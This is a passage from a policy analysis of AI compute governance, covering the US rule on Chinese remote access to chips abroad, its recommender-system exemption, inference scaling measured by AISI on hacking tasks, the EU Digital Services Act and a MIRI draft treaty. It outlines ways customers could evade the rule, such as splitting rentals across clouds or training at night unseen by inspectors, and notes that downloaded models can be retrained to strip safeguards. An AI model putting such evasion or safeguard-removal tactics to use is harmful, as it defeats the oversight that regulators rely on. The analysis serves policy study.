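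The threshold is too low for training the largest models. At 40% of their rated 16-bit speed, 758 H100s would take about 53 years to train a model the size of Grok 4, and a little over a year to reach the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. The same chips could train a smaller model, DeepSeek's V3, in about five months. DeepSeek reported that the training took about 2.8 million chip-hours on H800s, which have the same arithmetic speed as H100s.

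In the earlier illustration of AI search, one H100 could write almost two summaries a second, so 758 of them could write more than 110 million a day. A medium-sized Chinese company could therefore run a popular service abroad without coming under the rule.

TPP measures speed, so the threshold doesn't depend on how long a customer uses the chips. A company that rents 800 H100s for one day exceeds it, while one that rents 750 for a year stays below it, even though the second company could perform about 9 × 10^24 FLOP, more than 300 times as much computing as the first. A limit in chip-hours would avoid this, but a data centre would then often not learn that it needed a licence until the customer had used up its allowance.

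A customer could also rent 700 H100s from each of ten unconnected cloud companies. It would then have 7,000 chips, over nine times the threshold, without exceeding the threshold at any site. Officials might treat the sites as linked if the customer joined them for one large training run, but it would not need to join them to run separate experiments or answer users' requests. This is more practical for a start-up than for a large company, because replacing 60,000 Blackwell chips this way would take at least 180 sites.

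### What counts as a recommender system

The agency exempts "commercial recommender systems", such as those of online retailers and social media companies, because "these functions do not pose the same national security threat". The exact terms are in section 744.24 of the export regulations, but the examples and reason in the rule's preamble suggest how officials might treat other services.

| Work | Exempt? | Reason |
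|---|---|---|
| Choosing which products, posts or videos to show | Yes | These are the agency's own examples |
| Choosing advertisements on the same sites | Probably | The software also predicts what a person will click |
| Ranking products in a shop's search box | Probably | The typed words are one more clue to what the shopper wants |
| Ranking web pages in a search engine | Unclear | The models are similar, but a search engine is neither a shop nor a social network |
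| Writing an AI summary of search results | Probably not | A language model writes new text, as a chatbot does |
| Answering questions in a shopping app's chatbot | Probably not | The same model could answer questions about anything |

Web search is the most borderline case. The words "such as" in the exemption leave room for services the agency didn't name, and ranking web pages has no more obvious military use than ranking products. AI summaries are much harder to fit under the exemption, because the agency wants to restrict running advanced models as well as training them. A single page of search results could therefore be partly exempt. In the earlier illustration, ranking took about 2,300 chips and summaries took 18,000 or more, so most of the AI computing behind the page would need a licence.

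The reason for the exemption is sound for weapons and hacking, since choosing videos does not help anyone design a missile. The exemption also lets Chinese shopping and video companies with foreign users keep their recommendation software in data centres near those users, where it can respond quickly.

The case for the exemption is less convincing on propaganda. The agency's list of dangers includes "weaponized disinformation", and recommender systems determine what information hundreds of millions of people see. Congress voted in 2024 to force the sale of TikTok's American business partly because members feared that China could manipulate its recommendations. The agency could reply, largely correctly, that such manipulation requires control of the app rather than more chips. In that case, the exemption reflects a judgement about which harms export controls should address, not a finding that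 recommender systems are harmless.

### What a data centre would need to know

Because of the exemption, a data centre operator has to know what a customer's chips are doing. Without it, the operator would need to know only who owns the customer and how many chips the customer gets. Those facts are fairly easy to establish from contracts, company registers and bills, though a determined customer can hide its ownership. Whether the chips were training a model or answering users wouldn't matter, because the rule covers both.

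Suppose a Chinese video company wants to rent 5,000 H100s in Thailand to choose videos for its users. Their combined TPP is about 79 million, more than six times the threshold, so the arrangement depends on the exemption. The data centre would have to establish that:

- the customer's software really is a recommender system;
- the customer isn't passing chips on to another company, such as an AI lab with the same parent;
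- any other work stays below the threshold;
- all this remains true for as long as the customer has the chips.

The third condition is based on the assumption that exempt work doesn't count towards the threshold. If that is right, the company could use up to 757 of its 5,000 chips, about 15%, for a chatbot or for training language models. If exempt work does count, any other use of the chips could require a licence. Either way, knowing that the chips are *mostly* used to choose videos isn't enough to tell whether the company needs a licence.

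This is harder because the company can use the chips differently at different times of day. Fewer people watch videos at night, so the company might switch all 5,000 chips to training a language model for eight hours each night. After about 175 nights, it would have performed 10^25 FLOP. An inspector who came during the day would find the chips being used as agreed in the contract.

Outward signs such as power use would help less with these customers than with others, because companies also train recommender systems, and retrain them often as people's tastes and the available products change. The exemption presumably covers this training. If so, a detector that recognises only training in general would also flag honest customers. It would have to recognise which kind of model the chips were training, even when the customer had a reason to disguise it.

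The data centre could avoid much of this by running the software itself. The customer would supply a recommendation model and a stream of clicks and get back lists of videos, but would not control the chips directly. Many large platforms would refuse, because they change their software constantly and regard it as one of their most valuable secrets.

A cheaper option for the operator is to have the customer sign a statement and to watch for warning signs, such as sudden changes in network traffic or a request for fast links between thousands of chips. The legal test makes this more attractive, because an operator breaks the rule only if it knows about the forbidden use or ignores strong evidence of it. That protects honest operators, but a customer who lies well could train a model without anyone else having clearly broken the law.

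### Reactions and early effects

The Bureau of Industry and Security's announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), credits the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing the rule. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) reports that a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations had never seen the agency issue a rule it didn't write. The rule came out days after Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive over a relationship with a former executive of Megaspeed.

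John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House committee on China, welcomed the rule as an important step in closing loopholes that China had exploited for years (Select Committee on the CCP, *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting*, 2026).

Chinese companies expect to lose a lot of computing power. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told investors that the rule "sets everyone back in China" and would probably affect when the company could train its next models. Alibaba warned that the rule might disrupt some data-centre plans. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, had estimated in October that foreign data centres could provide about a third of China's AI computing power by the end of 2027, according to ABC News.

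The effects on start-ups seem more immediate. According to a Reuters report quoted in Slashdot's *US Curbs Push Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance From Nvidia To Local Chips* (2026), Z.AI is behind schedule on its next flagship model. Moonshot warned that losing access to foreign computing could lengthen the time between its major releases from six months to more than a year. Moonshot has an interest in making the rule look harmful, and Z.AI could have fallen behind for other reasons. But one would expect the rule to slow a lab that relies on rented chips and has no large stock of its own.

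Reuters also found that Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance were moving part of their 2027 budgets from Nvidia to Chinese suppliers. Tencent was considering moving up to half of what it spends on renting and buying Nvidia hardware. This supports Huang's long-standing argument that controls push China towards its own chips. But a separate part of the rule tightened checks on foundries, and TSMC suspended some advanced orders from Chinese designers, which could hold back Chinese chips too.

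Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* estimates that if the United States enforced the new rule, stopped smuggling and withdrew the H200 licences, American computing capacity in 2027 would be 12 times what Chinese companies could use, instead of 6 times. By 2030 the ratio could be anywhere from 5 to 17, depending mainly on how fast China expands its own chip production. The estimate combines all three measures, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the remote-access rule. Rhodium thinks a muddled compromise is more likely than full enforcement.

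Enforcement has begun. On 23 November the Commerce Department put Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian entities on its Entity List, which restricts what they can receive from the United States. Listing a company is easier than proving what a customer did with a particular chip, because officials can act against the company as a whole.

### Chips that never leave the United States

The rule covers only chips that someone has exported or transferred abroad. It does not apply to data centres in the United States, where Chinese companies can still rent chips.

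About 13% of China's remote access to American AI chips comes from data centres in the United States, according to a December report from the Center for Technology and Statecraft. The report estimates that ByteDance accounts for most of this (Rogelberg, 2026, *U.S. lawmakers crack down on smuggled chips*). By the end of 2026, ByteDance would be renting the equivalent of about 60,000 of Nvidia's top Blackwell chips, with a possible range of 10,000 to 200,000. Even 10,000 is about 30 times what the rule allows abroad without a licence.

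Some of those chips may be used to recommend videos for TikTok's American business rather than to help a Chinese AI lab. ByteDance owns 19.9% of that business, which needs a great deal of computing power for this. Outsiders cannot easily tell how many of the chips recommend videos and how many train ByteDance's language models. Officials would face the same uncertainty if they tried to extend the rule to American data centres and kept the exemption.

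Chinese companies may use this gap less than the law allows. The Carnegie Endowment has suggested that they prefer to rent outside the United States because the US government can collect intelligence more easily at home. But the November rule makes renting elsewhere less attractive, so more of them may now accept that risk. Huang told senators on 3 December that remote access was "a feature of the last policy", not a loophole, and that using chips remotely was largely the same as having them.

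The Remote Access Security Act would give the Commerce Department a more direct power by letting it control remote access under export law, as it does exports and transfers, even when no chip moves. The House of Representatives passed the bill by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026 and sent it to the Senate. The department could then write one rule covering a Chinese customer's use of chips in both Virginia and Malaysia. It would still have to decide whether to exempt recommender systems, and if it did, American cloud companies would have to work out which customers were using chips to recommend videos.

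## Duties on AI services in place of limits on their computing

Because search queries are so hard to meter, a government might regulate training but not inference. But people are harmed when someone uses a model, not when a company trains it, and many models can do more when they run with more computing power.

### What more computing does for a finished model

A model can use extra computing to reason for longer, try tools and correct its mistakes, or to make several separate attempts at a task. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a UK government body that tests frontier models, measured how much this helps in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026). AISI tested up to 12 models on seven sets of tasks in software engineering, mathematics, medicine, cybersecurity and general expert knowledge. The models could use between 5 million and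 100 million tokens per attempt, depending on the task. For most tasks this was at least ten times the usual limit.

The extra tokens made a large difference in cybersecurity. AISI rates hacking tasks by how long they take a skilled person. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, the best models could reliably complete tasks rated at about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens, and tasks rated at about 14 hours with 50 million. One test simulates an attack on a company's network that would take an expert roughly 20 hours. No model finished it with fewer than 30 million tokens.

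Attackers need little skill to benefit from this. In an earlier study of simulated attacks, AISI found that going from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59%, with no special expertise needed from the person running the model. AISI also found that each doubling of the tokens adds about the same number of percentage points to the success rate, so each further gain takes more tokens.

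Extra computing doesn't help everywhere. On a set of difficult medical questions, every model stopped improving within its usual limit. AISI thinks the gains are largest where a model can check its own work, for example by running code. In the cybersecurity tests, the model received automatic feedback on whether it had succeeded. A real attacker often gets this feedback too, since a break-in either works or doesn't, but a chatbot gets no such feedback on its medical advice.

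### How inference weakens rules based on training

Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, made an early case that this undermines training thresholds. It gives a rule of thumb for converting inference into training, in which an order of magnitude means a factor of ten:

effective orders of magnitude = orders of magnitude of pre-training + 0.7 × orders of magnitude of inference

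Suppose a developer trains a model with 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the EU's threshold, and then gives it 10,000 times the usual computing for each task. Increasing inference computing by four orders of magnitude improves performance as much as increasing training computing by 2.8, so the model would perform roughly like one trained with 10^27 FLOP. It would still be exempt from rules that start at 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP of training.

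The formula is only a rough guide, because many models reach a point where more computing stops helping. Ord doubted that a model at the level of GPT-4 could make good use of 100,000 times as much computing, but expected labs to keep raising the limit. AISI's later results support that expectation, because newer models gained more from extra tokens than older ones did.

Inference is also easier than training to spread over many sites, so a government that watches only the largest data centres would miss some of it.

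However, heavy use of inference makes each task more expensive. A lab that finishes training a model can use the same chips to run a vast number of copies at once. If each task needs 100 times as much computing, the lab can do only 1% as many tasks, so a new model has a smaller effect on the world on its first day. Someone who steals a model would face the same costs. Inference scaling therefore makes a few very capable uses possible before millions of them are affordable.

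A government could try to count inference computing toward the training threshold. Ord objects that current thresholds are meant to identify dangerous models, whereas this one would depend on how someone uses the model. The same model could be under the limit for one customer and over it for another.

### Why search is still a poor target

This is a good case for regulating some inference, but not for limiting the computing behind search. The danger arises when a customer who wants to do harm runs a capable model for a long time. A small model that ranks web pages can't break into a network, however many tokens it processes.

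A regulator could halve Google's computing for search and still leave enough for an enormous number of attacks. In the earlier illustration, a search engine wrote 32,000 summaries a second and processed 4,300 tokens for each. At that rate, it would process 50 million tokens, enough for one attempt at AISI's longer hacking tasks, in less than half a second. If the attacker's model were ten times larger, one attempt would take as much computing as the search engine uses in under four seconds.

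The argument is weaker for a search engine that also runs agents. If users can start long tasks from the search box, the company is offering the kind of service that AISI tested, and rules for agents should apply to it. Those rules would have to depend on which model is running, whom it is running for and what permissions it has, and a regulator can't learn any of this from a total of chip-hours.

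### Checking accounts and keeping records

An AI company can find out who its customers are and keep records of what they do. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) examined the services of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon and found that all four already link requests to customer accounts and count the tokens in each request. OpenAI keeps logs for 30 days by default to look for abuse. Google's cloud business keeps logs for 60 days for certain powerful models, including some of Anthropic's.

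An account is weaker evidence of who a customer is than a verified identity. Banks have to check who really owns a company before they take its money, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes a similar check for customers who rent large amounts of computing power, covering their owners, key staff and stated purpose. The cloud company could also add up each customer's chip-hours and raise a warning when the total reaches a set fraction of a legal threshold, without looking at code or data. A customer could avoid the warning by spreading its work over several cloud companies, unless those companies shared their records.

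Knowing who its customers are lets a company set different limits for them. Anthropic's published limits start at 30,000 input tokens a minute for new business customers and rise to as many as 10 million for established ones. An attack that used 50 million input tokens, none of them from a cache, would take a new customer about 28 hours and one at the highest limit five minutes. Someone with a hundred false accounts could get around the lower limit, so its effectiveness depends on how well the company checks identities.

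Identity checks seem reasonable for a business that wants to run powerful agents, but much less so for people using search. Anyone can use Google without an account. If the law required a verified account, Google could attach a name to searches about illness or debt, and the public would gain little protection from hacking.

Keeping full logs reduces privacy, even for business customers. Ansari argues that government monitoring of individual requests is closer to communications surveillance than to financial reporting, and that existing privacy laws don't settle how much of it is legal. OpenAI lets approved customers opt out of content storage, which protects confidential work but leaves investigators less to examine. A regulator could limit the intrusion by having companies keep token counts for everyone, but the content of requests only when an automatic check finds signs of abuse.

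### Duties on the company that makes the model

The EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 both use training-compute thresholds to decide which developers have safety duties, but the duties still matter after the model is in use. The EU's systemic-risk duties apply whichever product the model ends up in. Google's Gemini 3, which writes answers in Search, almost certainly took more than the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP to train, so Google has these duties for the model however many search answers it writes.

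AISI's measurements show a weakness in the duty to test models. A developer that tested its model with 2.5 million tokens per task might honestly report that it could do two hours of an expert hacker's work, while a customer with 50 million tokens could get 14 hours' worth. McFadyen and colleagues recommend reporting results over a wide range of token limits instead of a single score. A regulator could require tests at the largest token limit available to any customer. These tests would be expensive, but they would bring inference under the existing rules without metering anyone's requests.

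These duties intrude little on users' privacy because most of the testing happens before release. They don't help much with models below the threshold, or with models that anyone can download. A user who has downloaded a model can retrain it to remove its safeguards, and the developer can't withdraw it.

### The EU's Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act applies its strictest rules to the online platforms and search engines with the most users. The European Commission can designate a service as "very large" if it has at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. The Commission designated Google Search and Microsoft's Bing in 2023.

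A company that runs a very large search engine must assess the risks that its service and algorithms create for society, including risks to children, public health, elections and public security. It must take steps to reduce those risks, pay for independent audits and give approved researchers access to data. The Commission can fine the company up to 6% of its worldwide turnover for breaking these rules.

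On 31 August 2026 the Commission also designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine. Out-Law News' *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU* describes it as the first generative AI service to come under these rules. In October 2025 OpenAI had reported 120.4 million monthly users of ChatGPT's search function in the EU. That figure had since risen to 159.1 million, about three and a half times the threshold. OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply.

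Lawyers had disagreed about whether a chatbot could be a search engine. The Act defines a search engine as a service that lets people search, in principle, all websites. Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* (2026) argued that a service that writes an answer instead of listing links still fits this definition. The European Commission's *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act* calls ChatGPT a "hybrid service" that qualifies as a search engine because it can answer questions by searching the web.

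It is less clear which parts of ChatGPT the decision covers. Stan (2026), in *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform*, reads it as covering ChatGPT's information retrieval but not its chat function. According to Il Sole 24 Ore, it is still unclear whether the Commission will apply the Act to the whole service or only to the search-like features. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, note that the decision doesn't appear to separate ChatGPT's functions. They suggest that the chat function could count as a "related system", whose risks OpenAI would also have to assess.

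The Commission said in its announcement that it can investigate related systems where applicable, which gives some support to the wider reading. The distinction may also matter less in practice than in law. If one model produces both kinds of answer, a change that makes its search answers safer for children will probably affect its other answers too.

The Act avoids some of the problems of limiting search computing. The Commission doesn't have to decide how many searches a conversation contains or how many chips answered them. Companies publish their user numbers every six months, and these totals contain no information about individual users. Researchers can also examine AI summaries directly. Vermeulen and Lemoine report that the campaign group AlgorithmWatch is already using its right to request data to investigate whether Google's AI Overviews draw readers away from news sites.

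But the number of users is a poor measure of some dangers. A company that sold hacking agents to 10,000 customers would be far below the threshold. And if Google moved all its summaries to a model ten times larger, its duties under the Act would stay much the same, though it might need to reassess the risks. The Act is therefore useful against harms that grow with a service's audience, such as bad health advice or misleading answers before an election, but much less useful against harms that one determined customer can cause.

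### Twenty ways to govern inference

Ansari's September 2026 paper sorts twenty tools for governing inference into monitoring, verification and enforcement. It rates how ready each tool is, based mainly on the public documentation of the four AI companies.

| Rating | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Currently deployable | 15 | Token counts, account identity, rate limits, output filters, off-switches |
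| Near-term (2 to 3 years) | 2 | Signed proof that a model ran in a protected part of the hardware |
| Needs research (5 to 10 years) | 2 | Mathematical proof that a certain model produced an answer |
| Speculative | 1 | An energy reading for every request |

"Currently deployable" means only that at least one large company already sells or uses the underlying technology, so a regulator may not be able to rely on it. For example, all four companies filter what their models write, but each does it differently, so a law that simply required "output filtering" would mean something different at each company.

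The ratings are partly a matter of judgement. A second person rated seven of the twenty tools, agreeing with Ansari on five and rating the other two lower. The lowest rating also seems a little harsh, since Google has already measured the energy used by a typical Gemini prompt.

Ansari judges thirteen of the twenty tools adequate against a user with few resources, but only three against a user with the resources of a state, and none if the state runs the model itself. Most of the tools depend on the company that runs the model, and a state with its own data centre can switch them off.

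The paper then compares the twenty tools with the hardware measures in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, which Ansari also wrote.

| Relation to hardware measures | Number | Example for inference | Related hardware measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does a similar job | 9 | Counting tokens per request | A cloud company's billing records |
| Depends on hardware | 3 | Keeping inference within one country | Tracking where chips are |
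| Same aim, different method | 1 | Proof that a certain model produced an answer | Proof of training |
| No counterpart | 7 | Filtering outputs | None |

Three tools need hardware support because an AI company's records show which region it sent a request to, but not which chip processed it. A chip registry and location checks could help confirm those records.

Ansari argues that a government can choose between a hardware measure and the corresponding measure on inference only if companies can't easily replace training with inference. If they can, a rule at one stage pushes work to the other, and hardware-based tools become more important because both kinds of work need chips. Ansari reaches this conclusion by reasoning and doesn't test any actual rule, but the argument is consistent with Ord's concern about thresholds.

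The nine pairs are less interchangeable than the table suggests. A regulator looking for an undeclared training run would want a cloud company's bill, which might show that a lab rented 100,000 chips for a month. A regulator looking for a hacker would want token counts, which could show that one of the lab's customers had suddenly started using a thousand times as many tokens as before.

### Draft agreements that would allow monitored inference

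Some researchers have drafted international agreements that would control chips much more strictly but still let companies run AI services. One proposal, the "Global Compute Pause Button", combines chip registries with licences and hardware limits on how many operations a chip may perform.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, published a more detailed draft agreement in November 2025. Countries that joined would register every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s and let an international agency monitor it. They would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and allow runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP only under monitoring. Companies could keep running today's AI applications.

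Sixteen H100s fit in two ordinary servers and originally cost about $544,000. At 40% of their rated speed, they would need about five years to perform 10^24 FLOP, so a single cluster too small to require registration could not break the training limit quickly. The US rule on remote access starts at about 758 H100s, while MIRI's limit of 16 would cover many universities and small companies as well as the large platforms.

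A search company would have to register essentially all its AI chips. Even the 2,300 chips used just for ranking in the earlier illustration are more than 140 times the registration limit. But the company could use its chips to rank pages, choose advertisements and write summaries for as many people as it liked, because the draft limits the size of training runs, not the amount of inference.

The company would have more trouble improving its models. Assuming six operations per parameter for each token, it could train a new ranking model of BERT's original size on a trillion tokens with less than 10^21 FLOP, well below the level at which monitoring would begin. But a new summary model with 20 billion active parameters would reach 10^24 FLOP after about 8.3 trillion tokens. Developers often train on more tokens than that, so the company might have to keep its existing model or train a smaller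 one.

The inspectors would have to distinguish inference from training on millions of chips. Under the draft, the agency could slow the connections between chips, which hinders large training runs more than inference. It could also rerun a sample of the declared work to check that the results match. For a search engine, that sample would contain people's queries, so it should not leave the company's data centre.

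The draft would do more than any law now in force to stop an undeclared training run, but it would require very large political concessions. The United States and China would have to let inspectors into their most valuable data centres. The draft would also need verification technology that is not yet ready.

### What each approach would notice

| Approach | What the regulator can see | What it misses | Cost in privacy |
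|---|---|---|---|
| Identity checks and logs | Who uses a model, and how much | False accounts and models on private computers | High if logs include content |
| Duties on the developer | Test results, safeguards and incidents | Models below the threshold and altered copies | Low |
| Digital Services Act | Risks from services with huge audiences | Dangerous services with few users | Low for user counts, higher for research data |
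| Draft agreement on clusters | Where chips are, and large training runs | Harmful use of permitted models | Low for registration, higher if inspectors repeat users' requests |

Suppose a criminal buys access to a powerful model and makes 100 attempts to break into a hospital's network, using 50 million tokens each time. At $10 per million tokens, this would cost $50,000. The attempts would use about as much computing as 36 seconds of search summaries from a model of the same size, too little to notice in a company's total computing use. Counting users wouldn't reveal the criminal either, since they are one customer among millions. The AI company could notice the unusual activity on the account, and the model's safeguards might make it refuse the requests.

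If the criminal instead downloaded a model and ran it on 20 H100s, there would be no account to suspend. Inspectors under the MIRI draft would know about the cluster if its owner had registered it, but they would be checking for training, and the attack would look like permitted inference.
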